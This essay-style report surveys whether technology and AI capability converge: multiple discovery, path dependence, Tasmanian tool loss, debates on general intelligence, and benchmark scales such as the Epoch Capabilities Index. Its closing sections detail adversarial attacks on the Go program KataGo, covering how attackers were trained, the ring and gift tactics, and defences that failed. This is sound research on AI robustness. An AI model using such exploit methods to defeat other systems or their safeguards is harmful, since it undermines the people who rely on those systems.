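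Even the trunk may depend on which ideas look important in advance. Biologists ignored Gregor Mendel's 1865 theory of heredity for 35 years, until new questions made it relevant and three of them rediscovered it at almost the same time. Kelly also cites the psychologist Dean Simonton's finding that the number of discoverers per idea follows a Poisson distribution, the pattern that many independent chances produce. This supports Kelly's view that inventors are interchangeable, but not the claim that inventions are inevitable. If ideas had one discoverer each on average, 26% would have two or more, 37% would have exactly one and 37% would have none.

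War has come closer to a real replay by cutting scientists off from one another. During the First World War, citations to papers from the opposing side fell by 85%, and the two sides' research topics grew less alike each year. In the Second World War, at least six isolated teams in four countries worked out the same formula for whether a nuclear chain reaction can sustain itself. But they emphasised different factors, and four of the teams treated the result only as theory. Only two used it in their experiments, and one of those later helped build the bomb. Kelly concludes that the idea was inevitable but its form and use were not.

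He says the same of the light bulb, which had 23 inventors before Edison. Some kind of electric lamp was almost certain to appear, though not any particular bulb. This reading is reasonable, but the claim is weaker than it first seems. The inventors of 1880 had the same batteries, pumps, journals and customers, so they were responding to one environment, as the selection model would predict. Their agreement shows that the next step was within reach, but it isn't evidence of where the steps lead.

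*The future of AI is already written*, by the AI company Mechanize, draws a stronger conclusion from the same evidence, arguing that the "tech tree" of possible inventions is "discovered, not forged". Drago replies in *Technocalvinism* that people can still steer technology by developing some parts of it sooner than others. Clancy's figures support Drago's view for branches of the tree, where a delay of decades is quite possible, but they also suggest that an idea is hard to hide once many people can see it is important.

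### Accidents that last

Path dependence means that early events, even small ones, have a lasting effect on the outcome. In a simple model, an urn contains one red and one white ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this indefinitely. The proportion of red balls always settles down, but it is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0 and 100%. Nobody can predict the final proportion, and a second run would probably end at a different one.

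In 1985 the economic historian Paul David argued that the QWERTY keyboard had won in this way. Typists learned the layout that most offices had, and offices bought the layout that most typists knew, so QWERTY's early lead grew until switching was too expensive. David also thought the result was inefficient. August Dvorak had patented a different layout in 1936, and US Navy experiments suggested that its greater speed would repay the cost of retraining a typist within ten days.

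Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed this story in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990). They found the Navy's experiments badly designed and suspected that Dvorak, then a naval officer, had been involved in them. In a more careful government test in 1956, typists who switched to Dvorak's keyboard needed over 25 days of practice, at four hours a day, to regain their old speed. They then improved less with further training than typists who had stayed with QWERTY. Liebowitz and Margolis add that QWERTY had beaten many rival keyboards in open competition.

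Their reply greatly weakens the claim that the world is stuck with a bad keyboard, but it doesn't show that QWERTY was bound to win. French typists manage perfectly well with a different layout, AZERTY, so more than one layout can be stable, and history determined which one people adopted. Railways are a better example of a technical advantage that didn't decide the outcome. In 1845 Isambard Kingdom Brunel's seven-foot gauge outperformed the narrower standard gauge in official British trials. But the standard gauge already had about 1,900 miles of track to Brunel's 270 or so, and the last of his broad-gauge lines closed in 1892.

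Supporters of an endpoint can answer that rail gauge and keyboard layout are details, since railways work at any gauge and people can type on any keyboard. With this answer they can still defend convergence on broad capabilities, which Bostrom's idea of technological maturity requires, but they give up on predicting the design of any technology.

### Lost technology

Path dependence affects which technologies a society develops, but societies can also lose technologies they already have. Rising seas cut Tasmania off from mainland Australia more than 10,000 years ago. Aboriginal Tasmanians once made bone tools, but these disappear from the archaeological record by about 3,000 years ago. They also stopped eating fish. When Europeans arrived, Tasmanians had far fewer kinds of tools than mainland Aboriginal people.

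The anthropologist Joseph Henrich proposed in 2004 that there were too few people to keep complex skills alive. In his model, everyone tries to copy the most skilled person. Most copies are worse than the original, but a few are better, and a larger population produces more of these lucky improvements. He derived the result from the Price equation:

change in average skill = −α + β(0.577 + ln *N*)

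Here α is how far a typical copy falls short, β is how much copies vary, and *N* is the number of people learning from one another. If α is 7 times β, the skill survives in any population above about 620. A harder skill, with α 9 times β, survives only above about 4,600. An island of 4,000 people, roughly the population Henrich assumed for Tasmania, would keep the easier skill and gradually lose the harder one, even if everyone tried to learn from the best.

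Critics doubt both the model and the history. The anthropologist Dwight Read argued in 2006 that the tools of hunter-gatherers depend mainly on their environment, so a small toolkit may have suited Tasmania. Krist Vaesen and colleagues wrote in 2016 that the evidence doesn't support a general link between population size and cultural complexity, and questioned whether everyone in a real society can find and copy the best expert. The comparative data are mixed. Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd found in 2010 that larger island populations in Oceania had more kinds of fishing tools, but studies of hunter-gatherers elsewhere have often found that environmental risk matters more than population size.

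The Tasmanian evidence can't show which explanation is right, but neither fits the idea that technology advances automatically. Henrich argues that capability depends on a large network of learners and falls when the network shrinks. His critics argue that people stopped making tools that were no longer worth the effort, much as people in the Near East gave up carts.

### A direction nobody chose

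Large societies have lost technologies too, but over the past ten thousand years they have become far more powerful, which is hard to explain by drift alone. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist now at Google DeepMind, explained this in *On Technological Determinism* (2015) with a theory he called military-economic adaptationism. Societies differ in their technologies and in how they organise themselves around them, and some of these arrangements bring more wealth or military strength. Societies that have them conquer or outcompete the others, or frighten them into copying. Over time these arrangements spread, whether or not anyone prefers the world that results.

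Farming may have spread by selection. Many early farmers were shorter and less healthy than the foragers before them, but farming fed more people per square mile, and larger groups could take land from smaller ones. In *International Competition in Historical Materialism*, the philosopher Bertram describes a similar mechanism, in which better technology raises a society's chance of surviving conflict but doesn't guarantee it.

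Dafoe's argument also explains why historians disagree about how much choice people have. Someone who studies one factory over ten years will see managers and workers making real decisions, but over centuries and across continents, competition removes many of the alternatives. But this pressure depends on rivals. Japan's rulers restricted gun-making in the seventeenth century, and were able to do so while the country was at peace and largely closed to foreigners. After American warships arrived in 1853, Japan built a modern army and navy within a few decades.

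This is the best available argument that selection gives technology a long-run direction, but it doesn't establish an endpoint, because which technology wins depends on what rivals have. High stone walls were an excellent defence until attackers had good cannon. Their height then made them easy targets, so military engineers turned to low, thick earthworks. Competition pushed for stronger defences throughout, but the best design changed between 1300 and 1600 because the attackers' weapons did.

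### Progress without convergence

In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) reject the idea of an endpoint for society as well. They criticise what they call the Axiom of Rational Convergence, the assumption that rational people with enough time and information would eventually agree on one set of beliefs, values or plans. They compare it to Euclid's parallel axiom, which geometers can replace without contradiction to get a different geometry. Their preferred image comes from the philosopher Richard Rorty, who likened moral progress to sewing together a huge patchwork quilt rather than to seeing something deep and true more clearly.

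As evidence, Leibo and colleagues note that many moral and political disagreements persist despite education, information and time to think. People live together anyway, through courts, conventions and compromise. They apply this to AI with the example of two assistants, one for technical support and one for writing comedy. Both could run on the same model, but a joke that suits the comedy assistant would be unacceptable from the technical support assistant. A single system that had to behave acceptably everywhere would be bland, and so worse in each setting than a specialised system with the same abilities.

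The paper's argument is mostly about values and norms, despite its title, and it is persuasive on those subjects. It is less convincing when Leibo and colleagues extend it to facts, which they also treat as governed by local norms of evidence. The wartime physicists worked in secret under very different governments, often as enemies, and still found the same formula. The teams differed in how much importance they gave it and what they did with it.

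That distinction leaves plenty of room for a patchwork of technologies built on shared science, since communities that agree about physics can want different machines. Dafoe's mechanism is the main threat to the patchwork, because a community can keep its own way of doing things only while its neighbours are unable or unwilling to use a more powerful technology against it. Leibo and colleagues accept that some people and AI systems will seek power, and propose dividing authority among many institutions so that none can dominate. If that works, the institutions become part of the environment that determines which technologies spread.

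## Can intelligence be ranked on one scale?

Leibo and colleagues expect communities with different values to want different machines. Kevin Kelly goes further and argues that minds differ in so many ways that it makes no sense to call one smarter than another. If he is right, AI development can't be approaching a maximum of intelligence, because there is no single scale on which to measure intelligence.

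### Kelly's argument

Kelly's 2017 post on The Technium starts from the premise that intelligence has many dimensions. Nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse and an octopus by intelligence. A squirrel remembers where it hid several thousand acorns, which no human could do, but is much worse than humans at most other kinds of thinking. Kelly sees the same unevenness in machines such as calculators, which are better than us only at arithmetic.

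Kelly also claims that no mind is general. Human intelligence evolved to keep one species alive on one planet, so it would occupy only a corner of the space of all possible minds. An AI modelled on it would be just as specialised.

Kelly's last premise is a rule from engineering, "You cannot optimize every dimension." A Swiss army knife does many jobs tolerably but none very well, and Kelly expects the same of any mind that tries to do everything. After two hundred years of industry, some machines can outrun people and others can outlift them, but no single machine beats an average person at everything that person does. Kelly therefore expects AI to produce many kinds of unfamiliar minds, each ahead of us in some respects and behind in others.

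The comparison with industrial machines is weaker than it looks, because it is much easier to combine many abilities in software than in a physical machine. Nobody can turn a crane into a scalpel, but a computer can switch from chess to translation by loading another program.

### Better on every dimension

The computer scientist Ed Felten replied to Kelly in *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a post on the blog of CITP, a Princeton University research centre. He leaves open whether machine intelligence has many dimensions, but argues that "smarter than humans" would be meaningful even if it did. His example is playing centre field in baseball, which takes several skills, including running, throwing and hitting. Every major-league centre fielder is far better than Felten at all of them, and so is a better player than he is however one weighs the skills.

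This is dominance again, with skills in place of environments. The table gives made-up scores for two systems, one of which then improves.

| Task | System A | System B | System B after an upgrade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 70 | 60 | 75 |
| Arithmetic | 50 | 80 | 85 |
| Reading charts | 40 | 40 | 45 |

Before the upgrade, neither system is ahead on every task, so the ranking depends on the weights. If all three tasks count equally, B wins 60 to 53. If translation counts for 80% and the other two for 10% each, A wins 65 to 60. After the upgrade, B is ahead on every task, so it wins whatever the weights are.

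Kelly's argument about trade-offs doesn't rule out dominance, because it leaves out differences in total resources. Suppose a human mind has 10 units of some resource to divide between two tasks, while a machine has 30. The machine faces a trade-off too, since it can't use the same unit for both tasks. But it can put 15 into each, while a human can put at most 10 into either. Trade-offs may well prevent any machine from being the best possible at everything, but a machine with enough resources could still be better than humans at every task.

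Kelly's supporters can answer that dominance gets harder as the list of skills grows. If skills are unrelated, the chance that one of two randomly chosen systems dominates the other is 25% with three skills and 0.2% with ten. Leike and Hutter proved that, over all computable environments, no agent dominates another that behaves differently. Felten's reply therefore depends on a finite list of skills. A reader commented under the post that we know the component skills of a centre fielder but understand those of intelligence much less well.

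Felten expects machines to pass humans gradually, in one dimension after another, with a long period in which each side is better at some things. The length of that period depends partly on whether skills really are unrelated. If they tend to rise together, the actual rate of dominance is much higher than these percentages.

### General or universal?

In December 2025, two of the best-known people in AI argued publicly about whether any mind is general. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports that LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that general intelligence does not exist. He considers the generality of our own intelligence an illusion, and gives chess as an example. Playing it well means searching a huge tree of possible moves, and we don't have the memory for that. According to Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, LeCun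 had already called AGI a misnomer at an event in Paris, because human intelligence is "actually quite specialized".

Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepts that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in the kinds of problem it learns from. By "general" he means that a system's architecture would let it learn anything computable if it had enough time, memory and data, and he thinks that brains and large AI models both come close to this. He also finds it amazing that brains evolved for hunting and gathering could invent chess at all, even if people play it imperfectly.

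LeCun and Hassabis are mostly answering different questions. LeCun is talking about what a mind can do with the resources it has, and Hassabis about what it could do with as many as it needed. For example, a task might require a yes or no answer for every possible pattern of 60 black and white squares, of which there are 2^60, or about 10^18. If the right answers follow no rule, a learner with room for 10^15 bits can store less than a thousandth of them, while a learner with unlimited memory can store them all.

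Almost all tasks of this kind follow no rule, so LeCun is right that a finite mind can master only a tiny fraction of them. But, as with the No Free Lunch theorem, this limit matters little in practice, because nearly all the tasks such a mind can't master are noise.

Hassabis's definition, by contrast, is too easy to satisfy. A home computer from the 1980s would also count as general if it had unlimited memory and time and a suitable learning program. A forecaster needs to know what a system can learn at a price somebody will pay.

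Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's Gemini models, holds a view somewhere in between, The Decoder reported in 2026. He would probably have called today's models AGI if he had seen them seven years earlier, but he thinks they still can't learn from experience and make real breakthroughs.

### The case for specialists

LeCun then helped turn his objection into a proposal. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that the field should give up AGI as its goal, because they expect specialized systems to outperform general ones.

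Selection tends to favour specialists, because an organism that can live in several environments rarely has the ideal combination of traits for any one of them. Markets similarly weed out firms that don't perform well enough, and Goldfeder and colleagues expect buyers to drop AI models that are too expensive or inaccurate in the areas that matter to them. They also argue that a system with a fixed amount of energy has less for each task as the number of tasks grows, and that training on one task can make a system worse at another, which researchers call negative transfer. Their main example is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, which made dramatic gains by concentrating on that one problem. They conclude that different AI systems should handle tasks as different as predicting protein shapes and doing laundry.

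In place of AGI, they propose Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, which can learn to exceed humans at anything humans can do and can also learn useful tasks that humans can't do. They would measure it by how quickly a system learns new skills. They reject the idea that one architecture will be right for everything, partly because it suggests that AI would stop evolving once somebody found that architecture.

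The argument from finite resources depends on tasks having little in common. Suppose each of ten tasks takes 10 units of computation to learn, but 8 of those units teach skills that all ten tasks need, such as grammar and arithmetic. Ten specialists then need 100 units in total, while a general system learns the shared skills once and needs only 8 + 10 × 2 = 28. If the tasks share nothing, the general system also needs 100 units, and it needs more if learning some tasks makes others harder to learn (negative transfer).

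Language tasks turned out to have a great deal in common. Early large language models were trained only to predict the next word of fairly unselected web text, yet they overtook specialised systems at one language task after another. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes today's field as dominated by models at least intended to do everything, although some prominent specialised ones remain, such as the code-completion model in the programming tool Cursor. The success of general models is a serious problem for the prediction that specialised systems will outperform them. AlphaFold is a better example for Goldfeder and colleagues, since a system probably learns much less from web text about how proteins fold than about how to summarise a newspaper article.

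Goldfeder and colleagues allow for general systems that succeed by specialising internally. In some large models, for instance, a routing mechanism sends each input to only a few parts of the network. But this makes their claim hard to refute, because any general model that beats a specialist might count as a collection of specialists. A single product that writes, translates and programs is a general system, however it works inside.

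Selection doesn't always favour specialists. A laboratory that needs the most accurate protein structures will choose the best specialist, while an office that wants one assistant for everything will choose a generalist. Measuring the speed of learning still requires deciding how much each skill counts, because a system may learn languages quickly and physical skills slowly. Goldfeder and colleagues restrict the comparison to useful tasks but don't define "useful".

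### A bundle of correlations

In *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023), Scott Alexander defends the idea of greater and lesser intelligence without claiming that intelligence is a single thing. He treats concepts as bundles of useful correlations, and uses strength as an example. The boxer Mike Tyson is stronger than Alexander's grandmother because he would beat her at practically any test of strength. There may be no answer to whether Tyson is stronger than Arnold Schwarzenegger, since each might win some tests. The word "strength" is still useful because people with strong arms usually have strong legs too.

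Different mental abilities tend to go together. Alexander gives a correlation of 0.72 between verbal and maths scores on the SAT, an American university entrance test, which is close to the 0.76 he gives for the grip strength of a person's two hands. He adds that the former world chess champion Garry Kasparov scored 135 on an IQ test, which is high but not extraordinary. He thinks one can fairly take this as evidence either that abilities are closely related or that they are only loosely related.

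The "bitter lesson" of the title comes from the computer scientist Richard Sutton, who argued that methods that use more computation and data beat methods in which researchers program in their own understanding of a subject. Alexander therefore thinks a general-purpose learner will improve at many tasks at once as it gets bigger and has more data. He expects AI to become smarter than humans in many ways but perhaps not all, since humans aren't smarter than chimpanzees in every way.

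Goldfeder and colleagues accept Sutton's bitter lesson, which is about how much human knowledge to build into a system, and think it is consistent with their own claim. As computing power grows, engineers need to know less about proteins to build a system that predicts how they fold, but Goldfeder and colleagues expect the system to do better if it works only on proteins. This distinction is fair, because a developer can follow Sutton's lesson while training a system on just one subject.

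Alexander's account explains how we can compare very unequal minds without implying that intelligence has a maximum. It also makes ranking an empirical question, because a single scale is useful only while abilities remain correlated.

### How to put AI models on one scale

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) tested how well a single number can describe an AI model. They came from Google DeepMind and Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI.

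A single benchmark, or standard test for AI models, makes a poor scale because it covers only a narrow range of difficulty. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models score 94.8% and 94.9% on MaScQA, a materials-science test, but their scores differ by 18.7 percentage points on *FrontierMat* (2026), a harder test in the same field.

Ho and colleagues' solution resembles a method that examiners use to compare students who sat different papers. They give every model a capability C, and every benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, and predict each score with one formula:

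predicted score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The slope determines how quickly scores rise beyond that point. In their results, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and the strongest version of GPT-5 has 2.65. On an imaginary benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 3, GPT-4 would score 23% and GPT-5 would score 88%. If the difficulty were 4, GPT-4 would score about 0.1% and GPT-5 about 2%, so the scores would hardly distinguish the two models.

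Nobody knows the capabilities or difficulties in advance, so a computer adjusts them together until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, which covers about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Some models were tested on both old and new benchmarks, so the method can use their scores to compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark. The zero point is arbitrary, because adding the same amount to every capability and every difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged.

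Epoch AI uses this approach for its Epoch Capabilities Index, and sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. A model needs results on at least four benchmarks to get a score. The index has no maximum, because the curve in the formula approaches 100% without reaching it. If a model answered every question on every benchmark correctly, Epoch AI would know only that it was above the hardest benchmark, and would need harder ones to measure how far above. Epoch AI keeps adding benchmarks, and seven of those it announced in *The Epoch Brief* (2026) in July feed into the index.

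The order of models on the index means more than the distances between them. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ, where going from 115 to 130 may not be as big an increase in ability as going from 85 to 100. Assumptions in the statistical model, such as the shape of the curve, determine how far apart two scores are. A different curve could keep the same order but change the spacing.

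### How much one number explains

A single number for each AI model predicts its benchmark scores surprisingly well. Ho and colleagues' predictions account for an average of 71% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% on those with more than 40. Epoch AI also compared how pairs of benchmarks rank the same models and found a median correlation of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks of the same kind, such as two coding tests, and only slightly lower, at 0.68, for benchmarks of different kinds.

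Greg Burnham looked for further dimensions in Epoch AI's data using principal component analysis. This method finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variation, then the weighted sum that captures the most of what is left, and so on. The first component captured about half the variation and gave every benchmark a fairly similar positive weight. That share is lower than Ho and colleagues' figures, but they aren't directly comparable. Burnham used only benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores, and filled in missing scores with estimates.

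The next component was barely distinguishable from chance. Models scored highly on it if they were good at long tasks on a computer but weak at vision and advanced maths. A colleague of Burnham's recognised this profile as that of Anthropic's Claude. The five models that fitted it best were all Claude models, so Burnham named the component "Claudiness".

Later data confirm part of this. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* recalculates a model's index from its results in one field. A model with a maths index of 160 and a general index of 155 does as well at maths as a typical model with a general index of 160. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) uses this measure and finds that most generations of Claude have had a higher index for software than their general index. Claude's shortfall in maths may be shrinking, because the maths indexes of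 two recent models, Opus 4.6 and 4.7, were within a point of their general indexes.

### Why a common factor needn't be one ability

Burnham describes two worlds that would produce much the same scores. In the "deep" world, a single ability determines how well a model does at tasks that look unrelated, so improving that ability improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, there are many abilities, and each takes separate work. The scores still rise together because customers want all of these abilities and developers work on them all.

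An industry-wide trend can by itself produce a strong correlation between benchmarks. Suppose a model's score on each benchmark is the sum of that trend and a part specific to the benchmark, and that the trend's variance is three times that of the specific part. The correlation between any two benchmarks is then 3 ÷ (3 + 1), or 0.75, which is about what Epoch AI measured. Among models released in the same week, the trend would be the same, so the correlation would be zero. Epoch AI gives a similar warning about its own figures, since a model from 2019 will lose to one from 2025 on almost any test.

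Psychologists face the same problem when they rank people's intelligence. Charles Spearman noticed in 1904 that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and he attributed this to a single general intelligence. Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that many small abilities could produce the same pattern. If there are 1,000 unrelated abilities and each test draws on 500 of them at random, any two tests will share about 250, which gives a correlation of about 0.5.

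The choice of models also makes the common factor look stronger, because abilities at different tasks will naturally correlate in a sample made up only of general-purpose systems. A program like AlphaFold can't be tested on four general benchmarks, so it isn't in the data, and Epoch AI warns that highly specialised models may score low despite being very capable in their own field.

Burnham takes Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on coding and its models didn't become exceptional at advanced maths as a by-product. He thinks the specialised training data developers now pay for may be stronger evidence. Which world we are in matters for forecasts. In the deep world, progress on today's tasks will carry over to tasks nobody has worked on yet. In the contingent world, developers have to pay for every improvement and will make improvements where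 somebody wants them, as the selection model predicts.

Burnham suggests testing this with a benchmark that measures something unusual and that no developer has trained for.

### Jagged profiles

*An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) comes close to such a test. It gave six leading models 85 visual problems, such as counting the loops in a tangle or the separate regions in a picture. Three people averaged 96.1% on the same problems. The best model, GPT-5.5, got 9 of the 85 right, or 10.6%. Claude Fable 5, which does very well on reasoning and coding tests, got 3 right. The models also tended to succeed on different problems, as one would expect if no single ability decided the results. But Burnham warns that tests leading models do badly on attract more attention than tests they do well on, so results like these may exaggerate how uneven the models are.

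A jagged profile is a mix of abilities that are very strong and surprisingly weak compared with a human's. It explains why "human level" isn't a point on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index measures how hard a benchmark is for AI models, and no single capability score predicts that a typical adult would get near 100% on this visual test and near zero on research mathematics.

In November 2026, researchers at Google introduced a benchmark based on this unevenness, *Humanity's First Exam* (Oran Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026). It has 544 questions that most people find easy. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four close variants, so researchers can check whether a model that gets one right can also answer the others.

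The five best of the 18 models tested answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When a model had to be right on repeated tries and across all the variants, their average fell to 85.8%. Visual perception accounted for 73% of all the wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped much less with it than with questions about text and symbols.

These figures overstate how often models fail at easy questions in general, because Oran Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong at least once in four tries. The remaining errors still matter for long jobs. If a system gets each step right 97% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it completes twenty steps without an error only 54% of the time.

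Rewording a question can have a similar effect. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) gave about 20 models several versions of the same questions. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the median model scored 93.8% under the usual scoring. It answered 77.8% of the problems correctly in every wording and 97.8% in at least one. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, the corresponding figures were 49.3%, 18.5% and 76.6%.

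Even on a single task, two systems may have no definite ranking. Suppose system A solves 98% of problems at least once in several attempts but only 70% on every attempt, while system B solves 92% at least once and 88% on every attempt. A mathematician who can check proofs by computer should choose A, because failed attempts are easy to discard, but a company that wants a system to pay its invoices unsupervised should choose B.

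## What counts as capability when the environment contains rivals?

A benchmark stays the same however well a system does on it, but a rival can change its strategy. Games show this difference most clearly, because the rules are fixed, the results are clear and two programs can play each other thousands of times. Some games also have a known upper limit on performance.

### Perfect play and ratings

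In *Checkers Is Solved*, Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues (2007) proved that checkers is a draw if neither side makes a mistake. Their computers first worked backward from the end of the game and found the correct result for all 39 trillion positions with ten or fewer pieces. A second search worked forward from the opening until it reached positions with known results. Checkers has about 5 × 10^20 positions, but the forward search could ignore most of them, since a player who wants to avoid losing needs only one good reply to each of the opponent's moves. The proof provides an explicit strategy that never loses, with either colour, against any opponent, including any future program.

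But a strategy that never loses may not win often. The proof doesn't necessarily show how to win after the opponent makes a losing mistake. Suppose a player who draws every game enters a tournament with nine beginners and an expert who beats all the beginners. If a win earns one point and a draw earns half, the expert scores 9.5 out of 10 and the unbeatable player scores 5.

Ratings also depend on who else is playing. The standard system, which the physicist Arpad Elo devised for chess, predicts results from the difference between two ratings:

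A's expected score against B = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) ÷ 400))

Equal ratings give an expected score of 0.5, and a lead of 200 points gives 0.76. After each game, a player's rating rises or falls in proportion to the gap between the actual and expected scores. The curve of expected score against rating lead has the same shape as the one Ho and colleagues fitted to AI benchmarks, with an opponent's rating in place of a benchmark's difficulty.

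One number per player can't represent intransitivity, a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Suppose each of these wins happens 70% of the time and all three play each other equally often. Each player wins 70% of games against one opponent and 30% against the other, so all three have the same rating. The ratings therefore wrongly predict an even contest in every match. If C leaves, A's rating will settle about 147 points above B's, because 400 × log₁₀(0.7 ÷ 0.3) is 147. If B leaves instead, A's rating will settle about 147 points below C's, even though A plays the same way in both cases.

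The ratings can even rank the weaker side of a matchup higher. Suppose C stays, and A and B each play C ten times for every game they play against each other. The best-fitting ratings put B about 218 points ahead of A, although A still beats B 70% of the time.

### Games that look like spinning tops

Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) argue in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* that such cycles matter less as players improve, at least in games that people enjoy. They picture a game's strategies as a spinning top, where height represents skill and width represents how much the strategies at that level beat one another in cycles. The top is widest in the middle and narrow at both ends.

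One method for separating skill from cycles starts with a table of results between every pair of programs. It finds a mixture of programs that no single program can beat on average, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium. The programs in that mixture form the first cluster. The method then removes them and repeats the process on the rest. The order of the clusters measures skill, and the size of each cluster measures cycling. If the strategies are rock, paper, scissors and a fourth that loses to all three, the first cluster contains rock, paper and scissors, and the second contains only the fourth. If the strategies had a perfect ranking, every cluster would have one member.

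Czarnecki and colleagues also prove that very long cycles exist in many games. Each strategy can use its early moves to signal its identity, then win or lose according to a prearranged table. Go players can exchange at least 1,000 bits before the result is decided, which is enough for a cycle of 2^1000 strategies. These strategies are fairly weak because they lose some games on purpose, so they belong in the middle of the spinning top.

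The evidence that cycles become rarer above middling skill comes from nine real games, including noughts and crosses, Connect Four and StarCraft II. For most of them, Czarnecki and colleagues created about 1,000 programs by varying how far each one searched ahead and adding randomness. They also included programs designed to lose. The largest clusters appeared at middling skill. *JiangJun* (2023) reports the same pattern in xiangqi, or Chinese chess.

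Cycles must disappear at perfect play in a game like checkers, because every member of a cycle loses to another member and a perfect player never loses. Below perfection, stronger players make fewer mistakes, which plausibly leaves fewer weaknesses for a particular style to exploit, though this is not a theorem.

It also fails in some games. In Blotto, two players secretly divide their soldiers among several battlefields, and whoever sends more soldiers to a battlefield wins it. With six soldiers and three battlefields, the division 1-2-3 loses to 2-3-1, which loses to 3-1-2, which loses to 1-2-3. Czarnecki and colleagues found that Blotto's clusters keep growing as skill rises, because an expert has to choose unpredictably among more and more divisions.

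### How weak players beat a superhuman Go program

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) showed in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* that a player could beat one of the best Go programs without being good at Go. The best programs had seemed too strong to be caught in cycles, where A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program, had beaten the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016, and later programs were much stronger.

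KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, had learned mainly by playing against itself. Researchers trained an attacking program against a frozen copy of KataGo instead. The attacker learned only from its own moves and used KataGo's network to predict replies when it searched ahead. It started against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it began to win.

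The first attacker won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. A simple rule about passing stopped this. A second attacker learned to get KataGo to build a ring-shaped group of stones and then to capture that group. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, and often detected the danger only one move before losing the ring.

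This attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo used 4,096 search steps per move, which makes KataGo much stronger than any human. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo used ten million steps per move, which takes over an hour per move even on high-end consumer hardware. Training the attacker took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo.

Yet the results form a cycle in which the attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats amateurs, and amateurs can beat the attacker. The attacker would rate about 620 points above the strongest Go program based only on its games against KataGo, but below amateurs based on its games against them.

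Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the attacker's games and then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without help from a computer. Pelrine also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, enough for a human professional to beat practically anyone.

Wang and colleagues see a conflict between this result and the idea that Go becomes more transitive as skill increases. The conflict is real but limited, because perfect players would never fall for the attack, so cycles must still vanish at the very top. The experiment shows that KataGo could be far above humans and still a long way from perfect play. It also shows that Czarnecki and colleagues' sampling could miss such attacks, since their Go programs played on a three-by-three board and nobody had trained any of them to find another program's weaknesses.

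### Did later defences work?

In December 2022, KataGo's developers set a small share of its training games, at first 0.08%, to start from positions with rings. The original attacker soon stopped winning, but researchers could retrain it. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested newer versions of KataGo and two defences of their own. The table combines their results with those of Wang and colleagues.

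| KataGo version | Attack | Search steps per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Original ring attack | 4,096 | 97% |
| May 2023 | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023 | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | New "gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| May 2024 | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |

In the gift attack, which doesn't use rings, KataGo needlessly lets the attacker capture two stones and then can't recapture because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. More search helps against some of these attacks. The retrained ring attack won only 27% of games against the December 2023 version of KataGo at 65,536 steps of search, according to *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the same research group.

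Tseng and colleagues then ran a nine-round arms race, in each round training a defender against the latest attacker and then an attacker against the new defender. With a moderate amount of search, defenders usually beat every attacker from earlier rounds, so they had improved. But a new attacker, which had never played the earlier defenders, beat the final one 81% of the time at 512 steps, after less than 5% as much training computation. It had learned another version of the ring attack. Rings can differ in size, location and contents, and a defence against some versions didn't work against the rest.

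Their other defence replaced KataGo's usual type of neural network with a vision transformer, a different design for processing images, but ring attacks beat that too. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play is the cause, because a program that only plays against a copy of itself may never learn to handle strategies that neither copy tries.

It is unclear whether today's KataGo has the same weakness. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) still lists vulnerability to such attacks among the known flaws of programs of this kind. The KataGo project has since released a stronger network based on transformers, according to *Transformers are here*, an announcement by the Go analysis service AI Sensei. The 2024 experiment suggests that changing the architecture alone won't fix the weakness, but it tested a different network.

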